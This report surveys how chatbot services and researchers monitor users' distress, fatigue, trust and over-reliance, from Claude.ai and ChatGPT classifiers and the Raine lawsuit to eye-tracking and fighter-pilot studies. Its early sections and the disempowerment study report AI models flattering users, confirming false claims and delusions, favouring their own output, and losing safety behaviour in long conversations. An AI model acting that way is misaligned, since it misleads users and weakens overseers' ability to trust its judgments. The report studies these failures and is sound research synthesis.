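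One possible source of error is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the person it is talking to. *Towards Emotion Consistency Analysis of Large Language Models in Emotional Conversational Contexts* (2026) tested this with 1,195 dialogues between a person seeking help and a supporter. The researchers used a model to write extreme and moderate versions of the person's emotion, then used these versions in questions that assumed a false claim. The tested models tended to accept the claim, and their answers were particularly inconsistent when the emotion was moderate.

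The wording of the rating prompt may therefore affect the rating. "How tired is the user?" assumes that the user is tired, unlike "Is the user tired, alert or neither?" A user's false claim may also affect the rating. If a tired programmer insists on being wide awake, a sycophantic model may rate them as alert, in which case its estimate adds nothing to the programmer's self-report.

Another possible source of error is self-preference, a model's tendency to favor its own output. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. Panickssery and colleagues showed that GPT-4 can recognize text it has written, and linked this ability to self-preference. Wataoka and colleagues traced the preference to familiarity, since models score text higher when they find it predictable, and a model's own text is predictable to it. Some self-preference is harmless, because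 a strong model's answers may be better. But Chen and colleagues found that it causes evaluation errors disproportionately when the model is wrong. Tsui and colleagues found that models often fail to correct mistakes in their own output even though they correct identical mistakes from other sources.

This matters most for over-reliance. Suppose a user accepts 100 answers from a chatbot without checking them, and ten are wrong. If the chatbot still classifies those ten as correct, it will rate the user's trust as well calibrated. Self-preference could also lead a chatbot to attribute a user's curt reply to tiredness when the user was reacting to its bad suggestion.

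Khullar and colleagues found that models tend to rate an action more leniently when the conversation implies that they took it themselves, but that telling a model it took the action has little effect. They tested ratings of actions and answers, so extending the result to ratings of a user whom the model has been advising is an inference, though a plausible one where the rating depends on how good the advice was.

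A researcher could test this inference by having a chatbot rate its user at the end of a conversation, then having a new copy of the same model and a model from another company rate the user from the transcript. Reaction-time tests could provide the ground truth for fatigue, and errors planted in the chatbot's advice could provide it for over-reliance. If only the original chatbot were wrong, its participation in the conversation would be the likely cause. If the new copy made the same mistakes but the other company's model did not, the model itself would probably be the cause. If all three made the same mistakes, the two models might share the same errors, or the transcript might not contain enough evidence of the user's state.

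## Separate detectors in chatbot services

A chatbot company can use a second program, running alongside the model that writes the replies, to judge the user's state. This program is usually a classifier, a model that scores how likely a text is to belong to a category such as "self-harm". Because the classifier writes nothing to the user, it doesn't have to be helpful or stay consistent with earlier advice, as the replying model does.

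The company has to decide what the classifier reads. Processing only the latest message takes little compute, but "I'm done with all this" could refer to a tax return or to life, and only the earlier messages make clear which. The company also has to decide when the classifier runs. A classifier that runs before the reply can change which model answers, and one that runs on a finished reply can block it before the user sees it. One that runs hours later can only inform staff or researchers. Finally, the company has to decide what action, if any, the score triggers, such as a banner, a switch to another model, a human review or a message to a relative.

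### What OpenAI and Anthropic run

On Claude.ai, Anthropic runs a small classifier over active conversations to find signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When it finds them, a banner appears with helplines for the user's country. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the banner comes from "a separate detection system, not from Claude directly". The user can dismiss it without affecting their account, and it does not appear again for about two hours. Anthropic would rather show the banner needlessly than miss someone who needs it.

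The classifier also responds to fiction about suicide and, under Anthropic's protocol, to people asking how to help someone else. It then detects the subject of the conversation, which may have little to do with the state of the person typing. A novelist can get the same banner as a person in crisis, but can dismiss the false alarm with a click.

OpenAI's detectors have more varied consequences. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes classifiers that block ChatGPT replies that go against its safety training. Another process looks for users who are planning to harm others and sends their conversations to a small team, which can ban accounts and refer imminent threats to the police. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that OpenAI would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. *Strengthening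 ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* later reported that the company was moving such conversations to safer models.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult user nominate another adult as a contact, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring finds talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and encourages the user to get in touch first. Trained reviewers then assess the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short notice that contains none of the conversation. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can receive similar alerts.

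Human review makes more sense before notifying a friend or relative than before showing a banner, because a false alarm would reveal something private to that person. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is serious, and a detector flags 90% of the serious ones and 1% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it would flag 90 serious ones and 999 others, so about 8% of its flags would be correct. If reviewers approved all 90 and rejected 95% of the false alarms, about 64% of the notices would be correct.

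ChatGPT also suggests taking breaks during long sessions. OpenAI introduced these reminders with a plan to keep adjusting when they appear. In 2026, it similarly wrote that ChatGPT may suggest stepping away after extended use.

### From distress to fatigue, attention and trust

Both companies describe their distress detectors in far more detail than any other kind. Distress is also unusually easy for a text classifier to detect, because people often turn to a chatbot to write about it. Few people write to a chatbot about being slightly tired, and someone whose attention has drifted may not know it. A classifier that detects distress well could therefore be bad at detecting fatigue or inattention.

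OpenAI's 2025 post includes a case of fatigue. A person tells ChatGPT that they can drive around the clock because two nights without sleep have made them feel invincible. OpenAI conceded that ChatGPT might not recognize the danger and could subtly reinforce the belief by responding with curiosity. It planned an update that would make ChatGPT explain the risks of sleep deprivation and recommend rest. Fatigue would be harder to detect in a programmer who, unlike this person, doesn't mention a lack of sleep and simply makes more mistakes after midnight.

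The break reminder is the closest either service has to a fatigue monitor. It uses session length as a proxy for fatigue, which a chatbot cannot misread as it can a curt message. However, an engaging chatbot can make sessions longer, and session length is only loosely related to tiredness. A rested user may get a reminder after three hours, while someone who opens ChatGPT at the end of a night shift may act on its advice within ten minutes, without getting a reminder.

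Trust is even harder to detect. OpenAI lists emotional reliance among the problems it is working on, but a user who does not rely emotionally on a chatbot can still accept its wrong answers. A monitor of over-reliance must take account of how likely an answer is to be right, and none of the detectors described above does this.

### When conversations get long

In the same 2025 post, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented. OpenAI did not say how often this happens or how long a conversation has to be before it does.

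Anthropic's tests suggest one reason. The company had its models continue real conversations about suicide, self-harm or mental health struggles in which older versions of Claude had sometimes replied badly. Anthropic says such conversations are hard to turn around because a model treats the earlier replies as its own and tries to stay consistent with them. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and the older Opus 4.1 36%.

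The test also resembles what happens when a company routes a conversation to a different model partway through. The new model may be safer, but if it reads the earlier replies, it can continue in the same vein. Anthropic ran a similar test with conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic had not selected these conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction. Still, switching models may help less when a user trusts a chatbot too much than when a user is in crisis.

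A separate classifier can avoid this problem if it scores each message, or each short stretch of conversation, independently. It then treats message 400 the same way as message 4. The classifier also doesn't read the chatbot's replies as its own past actions, which Khullar and colleagues found models tend to judge more leniently.

A classifier that reads only short stretches may miss risk that builds up slowly. A question about a medicine's maximum dose looks ordinary unless the user wrote something worrying an hour earlier, perhaps in another conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a partial solution in which a model trained for safety reasoning writes short notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of danger. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them when they are relevant to a serious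 safety concern.

OpenAI reported that, in internal tests of long conversations, its updates improved the rate of safe responses by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It gave no starting rates, so if 50% is a relative gain, the rate could have risen from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained errors, which can carry over into a user's later conversations. The notes give the replying model better information, but that model still decides what to do about them, and the second model has no authority of its own.

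A separate classifier can also make mistakes. OpenAI wrote that when ChatGPT has failed to block content it should have blocked, it was usually because the classifier underestimated the content's severity.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their claims about the company's detectors are allegations, and OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

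In the *First Amended Complaint*, Edelson PC's lawyers for the family of a teenager who died by suicide allege that OpenAI's own systems "tracked but never stopped" his decline. According to the supporting figures, which Tech Policy Press quotes, OpenAI's system allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with confidence above 50% and 23 above 90%. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* includes the family's allegation that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations or flagged messages for human review. The family claims that OpenAI used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for self-harm.

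In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that a full reading of his chats shows his death "was not caused by ChatGPT" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). The company added that he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it. It also attributed the harm in whole or in part to his "misuse" of ChatGPT, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

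In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and paused them until the court assigned a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) includes Raine in its list of cases. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment until the facts emerge in court. The Hindustan Times' later round-up lists Raine without reporting a trial date or a ruling. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately in October 2026, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

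The two sides' main factual claims can both be true, because the suggestions to seek help came from the generating system and the alleged flags came from a separate detector. ChatGPT could have recommended help 100 times without anyone at OpenAI acting on a single flag. The family's complaint, if accurate, describes a monitor that worked as a sensor but could not stop the conversation or bring in a person. A more accurate detector would not have changed that, and neither would a different cutoff, since even a cutoff of 90% would have produced 23 alarms.

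The figures don't show what the right action would have been. A score of 90% presumably means that the message very probably concerns self-harm, not that the writer has a 90% chance of dying. The pattern over time may be more informative than any one score. Edelson PC alleges that Raine went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, and that messages with self-harm language increased tenfold. A detector that scores messages one at a time can flag every one without registering the increase, unless it also keeps a count for each user.

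Ending a conversation can also do harm, by cutting off someone who has nobody else to talk to. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm, and that in May 2024 OpenAI instructed it to let users feel heard and never "change or quit the conversation". A detector that could end conversations would have contradicted that instruction. Human review avoids the choice between ending a conversation and letting it continue, but in August 2025 OpenAI described such review only for threats to other people. It was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. With the later alerts to parents and trusted contacts, its detectors can do more, but only for users who have set up the alerts.

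### Searching 1.5 million conversations for ceded judgment

A company can also run a detector on past conversations to learn how common a problem is. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1,499,397 Claude.ai conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025, for signs that users were giving up their own judgment to Claude. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233, or 7.35% of the full sample. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these on seven features, from "none" to "severe". Three features describe ways a conversation could lead a user to false beliefs, or to judgments and actions at odds with their own values. The researchers call this disempowerment potential, because a transcript rarely shows what the user's values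 are or what the user did next. The other four describe conditions that may make this more likely. The table gives the number of conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe and that the researchers then analyzed in detail, along with their share of the full sample.

| Feature | What a severe case looks like | Conversations | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 7,200 | 0.48% |
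| Value judgment distortion potential | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the AI | 7,883 | 0.53% |
| Action distortion potential | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 13,172 | 0.88% |
| Authority projection | The user submits to the AI as a master or a god | 539 | 0.04% |
| Attachment | The user's identity depends on the AI | 4,150 | 0.28% |
| Reliance and dependency | The user cannot get through the day without the AI | 3,850 | 0.26% |
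| Vulnerability | The user is in acute crisis | 31,222 | 2.08% |

Severe ratings were rarer. Opus found severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of conversations and severe vulnerability in about one in 300. Rates depended heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development. In 0.048% of all conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they found signs that a user had acted against their own values, such as by sending a message Claude wrote and regretting it.

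Reliance and authority projection are closer to trust than distress is, but they still don't measure trust calibration. A programmer who accepts every line of Claude's code without reading it may never write anything that suggests dependency, and the screening model would probably discard the conversation as technical. Detecting this kind of over-reliance requires a record of what the user accepted and checked, which studies of AI advice get from interaction logs.

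Users' own feedback would not have exposed the problem. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which users had acted against their values received a lower share than average, probably because many noticed and regretted it.

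To validate the ratings, one person rated 50 English conversations on all seven features. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Being within one level is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a model that always answered "mild" would meet it for everything except "severe". Because there was only one human rater, we also can't tell how often two people would have agreed.

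Fifty conversations are too few to confirm rates as low as 0.076%. That rate corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those that Opus rated. If Opus had wrongly given a severe rating to 1% of the conversations it read, nearly all of the 1,140 would be false alarms. Yet a random set of 50 would contain no such error about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their figures as precise. They also report that some conversations were wrongly flagged for authority projection when the user had ordered Claude to call the user "Master".

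### One company, one text

The classifier in this study lacks an independent signal, because it reads the same words as the replying model. It is also only partly independent of the models it rates. By the study's estimates, Opus was rating replies from Opus 4.5 in 13% of the sampled conversations. Nearly all the rest were with closely related models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (62%) and Haiku 4.5 (22%).

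How much this matters depends on the feature. To rate reliance, Opus has to recognize statements such as "I can't get through my day without you", which doesn't require judging the quality of Claude's advice. To rate reality distortion, it has to detect that Claude confirmed something false. Its instructions are to use its best judgment of the scientific consensus and not to research every claim. If Sonnet confirms a false claim that Opus would also judge to be true, Opus will probably rate the conversation "none". The detector is therefore weakest on the errors that Claude is least likely to point out to the user.

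The test of the screening model has a similar flaw. Sharma and colleagues ran Haiku and Opus on the same 5,000 conversations and found that Haiku discarded 12% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on any feature. They treated Opus's ratings as the ground truth, so a conversation that both models misread did not count as a miss. More human ratings would reveal some of these shared errors. Replacing Opus with another company's model might reveal fewer, since leading models from different companies also share many errors.

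The same company also decides which results to publish. Anthropic's account of its safeguards gives detailed figures for how well Claude responds to people at risk, but no miss rate or false alarm rate for the classifier that triggers the banner. Outsiders can partly test a detector. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, used test accounts representing teenagers and found that crisis resources appeared when testers signaled self-harm. These testers have no stake in the company's success, but they know what they are pretending to feel and can make it obvious. Measuring how many real users a detector misses would require access to conversations it did not flag and another way to find out whether those users were at risk.

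## Eye tracking, body sensors and interaction logs in studies of AI advice

A text classifier that runs alongside a chatbot uses the same conversation as the chatbot, whereas an eye tracker or a skin sensor collects data from the user's body. The AI can still affect those data, because people look at a screen differently when it shows advice. In *Eyes Can’t Always Tell*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether an eye tracker could estimate people's mental effort and confidence as they checked facts with and without an AI's help.

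### Checking facts with correct, incorrect or no advice

The 54 participants, 48 of them women and two-thirds aged 18 to 24, each judged 12 claims true or false. Each claim appeared on screen with some evidence about it. Four claims came with no AI advice, four with correct advice, and four with wrong advice, which the researchers created by flipping the AI's recommendation while keeping its length and format similar.

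After each claim, participants rated their confidence and their mental effort, or cognitive load, from 1 to 7. The eye tracker recorded their pupil size and where they looked. From the gaze data, the researchers counted fixations, when the eyes rest on a spot, and saccades, the jumps between fixations. They counted these separately for the evidence, the advice and the rating panel.

| Average result | No AI | Correct advice | Incorrect advice |
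|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive load (1–7) | 3.56 | 3.18 | 3.38 |
| Confidence (1–7) | 5.22 | 5.93 | 5.79 |
| Correct decisions | 78% | 77% | 82% |

Advice made people more confident whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy did not differ significantly between conditions, so the 82% accuracy with wrong advice is not evidence that bad advice helps. Load was significantly lower with correct advice than in the other two conditions.

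The experiment produced little over-reliance for a sensor to detect. Each claim had only two possible answers, so a participant who was wrong after incorrect advice had agreed with it. Participants agreed with incorrect advice 18% of the time, but they were wrong 22% of the time without advice. The advice was probably easy to check because the evidence was on the same screen.

Without AI, participants made more and longer fixations on the evidence, and their pupils were larger. With correct advice, they looked at the evidence less. With incorrect advice, they went back to the evidence more than they did with correct advice, and they took longest to move on to the rating panel.

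### What the eye tracker could predict

The researchers then trained seven standard machine-learning algorithms to predict from the eye-tracking data whether a participant's load and confidence were high or low, and whether the decision was correct. They trained each model on all participants but one, tested it on the person left out, and repeated this for every participant.

Testing on new people matters because reading speed and pupil size vary from person to person. A model trained on some of a person's trials can identify that person from their eye data and predict high effort because they usually report it. The model would then score well on their other trials without detecting effort, but would fail on new users.

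Most of the algorithms predicted with about 79% accuracy whether a participant had made the correct decision. Participants were correct about 79% of the time, so a model that always predicted "correct" would score just as well and never detect a mistake. Sun, Wei and colleagues, however, take the algorithms' accuracy as a sign that gaze carries robust information about decisions.

The AUC, or "area under the curve", avoids this problem. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen correct decision a higher score than a randomly chosen mistake, with a tie counting as half. A model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1, however rare mistakes are. The curve plots the share of true cases the model detects against its false alarm rate as the cutoff moves from strict to lenient, and the area under it equals this probability.

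The table gives the median AUC of the seven algorithms. The first column is for models trained on all trials, and the other columns are for models trained and tested within one condition.

| What the model predicted | All trials | No AI | Correct advice | Incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High cognitive load | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| High confidence | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Correct decision | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

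Within each condition, the models could barely distinguish correct decisions from mistakes. They did better on load and confidence, but not well enough for a useful alarm. If a model's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for each state, its sensitivity at a false alarm rate f is:

sensitivity = Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC) + Φ⁻¹(f))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A monitor with an AUC of 0.64 and a false alarm rate of 5% would catch only about 13% of high-load moments. The hypothetical monitor used earlier to illustrate false alarms, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, would have an AUC of about 0.98.

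Even these modest results may overstate how well the models would perform in ordinary use. The models' data included how participants looked at the rating panel, and these features were among the most informative for predicting confidence. The eye tracker therefore partly recorded people entering the answer that the model had to predict. A programmer or doctor at work would have no rating panel to look at, so the models would lack these data.

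### A sensor calibrated on people without AI

Eye tracking predicted load and confidence best when there was no AI. For load, the median AUC fell from 0.67 without AI to 0.55 with correct advice. For confidence, it fell from 0.68 without AI to 0.59 with incorrect advice. Each condition had at most 216 trials, so a single AUC is uncertain by about ±0.08, and the exact sizes of these drops are not reliable. Still, it makes sense that advice would make gaze harder to interpret. A person who barely looks at the evidence may have found the claim easy or stopped trying, and with AI they may also be relying on the advice.

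Sun, Wei and colleagues did not train a model on the trials without AI and test it on those with AI, so they did not directly measure how badly a sensor calibrated without AI would perform. But the changes in gaze suggest how it could fail. Suppose a newspaper calibrates an eye tracker on fact-checkers working without AI and sets an alarm for anyone who looks at the evidence unusually little. If it then gives them an AI that is usually right, they will look at the evidence less, and the alarm will go off more often even if they make no more mistakes. If the newspaper loosens the cutoff to stop these false alarms, it may miss a fact-checker who accepts a wrong answer without reading the evidence.

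Sun, Wei and colleagues recommend giving the model information about the AI condition, including whether the advice is correct. A monitor can easily detect whether advice is on the screen, but it normally can't determine whether it is correct.

The researchers tested a version that used a separate model for each condition's trials. It had a lower AUC than the model trained on all trials for six of the seven algorithms when predicting load, and for all seven when predicting confidence, even though it had information about whether the advice was right. This is probably because each separate model had only a third of the data to learn from. A company that wanted to recalibrate a sensor for people working with AI might therefore need much more data than this experiment collected.

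A questionnaire completed before the experiment predicted load about as well as the eye tracker did. It covered participants' age, education, experience with AI and general tendency to trust technology. The median AUC was 0.67 for the questionnaire, 0.64 for the eye-tracking data and 0.74 for the two together. However, each participant's answers were the same for all 12 claims, so they could help identify people who tended to report high load but couldn't detect changes in a person's load from claim to claim. They may still give a monitor a sensible starting point for a new user.

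### Predicting trust from the body

Three studies from 2025 tried to predict trust. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) recorded people's gaze, heart activity, skin conductance and skin temperature as they read answers to health questions, written by either professionals or a language model. Shamszare and Choudhury (2025), in *Multi-Modal Machine Learning for Early Trust Prediction in Human-AI Interaction*, filmed people's faces and measured their skin conductance as they used an ADHD app and chose between an AI's recommendation and a human's. Guo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *PPTP*, recorded heart, skin and muscle signals from people who took turns with an automated system to stack blocks using a robotic arm.

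| Study | People | Ground truth | Reported accuracy | Accuracy from guessing | Tested on new people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, Ma and colleagues | 40 | Trust questionnaire after each answer | 73% (high or low trust) | About 50% | Yes |
| Shamszare and Choudhury | 60 | Choice of the AI's recommendation over the human's | 83% | 67% | Apparently, since 60 people made 60 decisions |
| Guo and colleagues | 30 | Trust questionnaire after each block | 81% (low, medium or high trust) | 33% if the levels were equally common | Not stated |

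The 83% accuracy in the ADHD study means that the model correctly predicted the choices of 10 of the 12 people in the test set. Eight of the 12 had chosen the AI's recommendation, so always guessing "AI" would have been right eight times. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy runs from about 52% to 98%. Shamszare and Choudhury compared their models with a baseline that always guessed the less common choice and was therefore right only 33% of the time.

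A model that used only facial data was also right for 10 of the 12 people, so adding skin conductance raised the AUC from 0.78 to 0.87 but produced no more correct predictions. Predictions based on signals from three to six seconds before the decision were right for 10 people, and predictions based on the last three seconds were right for nine. The researchers take the difference as a sign that trust shows in the body early, but the difference is only one person. Some people may also have chosen the AI's recommendation because it suited them better, not because they trusted the AI.

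The health study gives better evidence that gaze contains some information about trust, because Sun, Ma and colleagues tested every model on people whose data had not been used to train it. They split trust scores at the median, so guessing would be right about half the time. The 73% came from the best of ten algorithms, and choosing it after the test somewhat inflates the result. The worst algorithm scored 51%. Adding the heart and skin signals did not improve on 73%, and none of those signals correlated with trust individually. But they helped predict the exact trust score. The best model explained 35% of the variation with gaze and body signals, compared with 25% with gaze alone.

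The health study had the same problem with the rating panel as the fact-checking study. People who trusted an answer less moved their eyes more while filling in the trust questionnaire, and the models could use those movements. The study also shows that trust can change without any change in reliability. Participants trusted an answer more when it was labeled as coming from a human professional than from an AI, regardless of who had written it.

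The block-stacking study reported high accuracy on a harder task, but it is the least clear about what the model detected. Guo and colleagues varied the difficulty by letting participants see the blocks directly, through cameras, or through cameras with inverted images. Both trust in the robot and cognitive load were lowest in the easiest version and highest in the hardest, so a model could have scored well by detecting effort and labeling it as trust. Such a model would fail in a job where a person worked hard because they distrusted the robot.

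To supplement the body signals, the researchers used the cameras to measure how well the construction was going. For each block above the bottom layer, they multiplied its distance from the center of its support by the number of its layer, giving a score S. They then estimated the risk of collapse after n blocks as:

Fₙ = Sₙ + 0.8Sₙ₋₁ + 0.8²Sₙ₋₂ + …

The performance measure gives recent blocks the most weight. The model's accuracy was 78.5% with body signals alone, 73.1% with this measure alone and 81.1% with both. The cameras gave a separate monitor some of the information about the work that a skin or heart sensor lacks.

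The 81.1% result might not hold for a new person. Guo and colleagues cut the recordings into windows of three seconds or less and assigned the same trust level to every window between two questionnaires. If windows from the same minute ended up in both the training and the test data, the model could score well by matching nearly identical heartbeats. Guo and colleagues do not state how they divided the data.

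### Mind wandering on video

Attention may be as hard to read from a face as trust. *Can Computers Outperform Humans in Detecting User Zone-Outs?* (2022) compared software with people at detecting mind wandering. The researchers filmed the faces and upper bodies of people reading on a computer, and used the ten seconds of video before each report of mind wandering. A machine-learning model had an AUC of 0.598, and the pooled judgments of nine untrained observers had one of 0.589. Combining the two raised the AUC to 0.644. Assuming normally distributed scores and a 5% false alarm rate, the model alone would catch about 10% of episodes and the combination about 13%.

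The improvement suggests that the model and the observers used different cues, so each corrected some of the other's errors. By contrast, going beyond three or four observers helped little, as one would expect if they all misjudged the same faces. The observers' poor results also suggest that ten seconds of video may not contain much evidence of mind wandering. The study used readers' own reports as ground truth, which can't include episodes the readers never noticed.

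These results come from 2022 software, and newer vision models may do better. Eye tracking in the 2026 fact-checking experiment achieved a median AUC of 0.64 for both load and confidence, no higher than the combined result for mind wandering. The two studies measured different states during different tasks, so comparing them can't show whether detection of mind wandering has improved.

### Signs of over-reliance in clicks and pasted text

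Some monitors record what people do on the screen, so they need no camera or body sensor. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for patterns in the clicks and keystrokes of people who relied too much on a chatbot. In the study, 77 people from two universities used a chatbot based on GPT-4 to rank survival items by importance, summarize an article and plan a trip. The researchers had planted plausible false information in the chatbot's answers.

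The researchers measured over-reliance by how much of the false information affected participants' final work. Unlike a trust questionnaire, this measure doesn't depend on people's insight into their own behavior, and accepting an answer counts as over-reliance only if the answer is wrong.

Liu and colleagues used a browser extension to record participants' mouse movements, clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting, deletions, and pauses of three seconds or more. It also recorded when participants switched to another window, a sign that they might be checking an answer elsewhere. The researchers divided these records into short segments, grouped similar segments, and found five patterns linked to over-reliance.

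Participants who rejected most of the false information tended to read the task carefully at the start. After checking the chatbot's answer, they worked more independently and often edited text they had pasted. Those who accepted more of it tended to skip the initial reading, paste whole sections and keep returning to the chatbot's answers. Some hesitated and asked the chatbot follow-up questions but still accepted the false information. A monitor that treated follow-up questions as a sign of careful checking would misjudge these users.

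The experiment may have encouraged some of this behavior, because the researchers told participants to use the chatbot and set time limits that made the tasks hard to finish without it. People with more time might paste less, or might paste just as much and check what they pasted afterwards. The researchers describe the five patterns as a basis for detecting over-reliance in real time. Doing so would also require testing how well the patterns identify over-reliance in new users and tasks.

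In ordinary use, unlike in experiments with planted errors, a monitor doesn't know which answers are wrong and can use only the user's behavior. Suppose a chatbot gets one answer in 20 wrong, and a log identifies exactly which answers users paste without reading. If users do this equally often with right and wrong answers, 95% of the flagged answers will be correct. The clicks can also look identical whether a user pastes an unread restaurant recommendation, which may be reasonable, or an unread drug dose, which may be reckless.

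### Approving a coding agent's actions

The same problem arises with coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. An agent may ask the programmer to approve an action first, and the answer is easy to log. But the share of requests a programmer approves is a poor measure of how carefully they read them. Liu and colleagues cite research by Ziegler and colleagues in which the acceptance rate for an AI's code suggestions was a good predictor of how productive programmers felt. A high acceptance rate can simply mean that the suggestions are good.

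Suppose an agent makes 200 requests in a day, and the programmer should refuse two of them. A programmer who reads every request will approve 99% of them, and one who reads none will approve 100%.

Response times are more informative, though they are better evidence of inattention than of attention. A programmer who approves a 300-line change after two seconds has not read it, while one who takes five minutes may have studied every line or been away from the desk. An eye tracker could show whether the programmer looked at the code, but programmers may look at code differently once they have learned to trust the agent.

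A company could measure attention more directly by planting requests that a careful programmer would refuse, much as Liu and colleagues planted false information. The software would have to block the requested actions even if the programmer approved them. The company would also need a fairly large number of planted requests. If a programmer refused 10 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their true refusal rate would run from about 27% to 73%. With 50 refusals out of 100, it would narrow to about 40% to 60%, but at one planted request per working day, this would take about five months. Planting them more often would shorten this, but programmers who came to expect them might read every request more carefully.

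## Fighter pilots supervising an AI that flies the aircraft

A pilot who overlooks an AI's mistake in a dogfight may have only seconds to save the aircraft, whereas a programmer who approves a bad command too quickly can often undo it. In 2019, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, started the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program to develop AI that can fly a fighter in close combat and that pilots will trust. In ACE, the pilot plans the engagement and chooses targets and weapons, while the AI maneuvers the aircraft.

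DARPA (2019) expected dogfights to be rare in future but chose them as a test because new fighter pilots already build skill and trust by learning to dogfight. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), an AI defeated an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator in August 2020, and several AIs flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022. In 2023, DARPA flew the AI-controlled X-62A against a human-piloted F-16. The safety pilots on board could disengage the AI but never had to during the dogfights, according to AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*.

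An ACE pilot has to divide attention between the AI's flying and the rest of the battle. The pilot gains little from the AI if they check it constantly, but can't catch its mistakes if they never check. A monitor therefore has to estimate how well calibrated the pilot's trust in the AI is, as well as how alert the pilot is.

### Signs of trust in live flight

The University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory uses two-seat L-29 jet trainers to measure pilots' trust, with cockpit sensors that record physiological responses. According to *Automating Flight Control*, a safety pilot carried out the AI's control inputs, so the pilot under test could experience the AI's maneuvers in a real aircraft without the AI having direct control.

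In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (2022), Highland, Schnell and colleagues asked nine pilots to manage a mission while monitoring an autonomous agent that controlled their aircraft in a dogfight. Over nine live-flight scenarios, the researchers recorded the pilots' gaze, mental workload and performance on the mission task. They identified three possible signs of trust: whether the pilot disengaged the AI, the share of the pilot's glances that went to checking it (the cross-check ratio), and workload. A pilot who trusts the AI would presumably disengage it less, check it less and find the work less demanding.

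Each sign has other explanations, and workload depends partly on the fight. *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft* (Thompson, 2022) examines how workload varies between phases of a dogfight and with factors such as the distance between the aircraft. If a close pass raises workload by itself, a monitor that ignores distance could wrongly register a loss of trust. Few glances at the AI suggest trust when workload is low, but when it is high the pilot may be too busy to check.

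Highland and colleagues validated their measures against conventional self-reports of trust, so the measures contain some information about how the pilots felt, but nine pilots are too few to show how well they would work for others. With more frequent self-reports, researchers could check the measures over shorter intervals. Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms*, collected self-reports every 30 to 60 seconds from 22 people supervising simulated drones, but a pilot in a dogfight has less time to answer.

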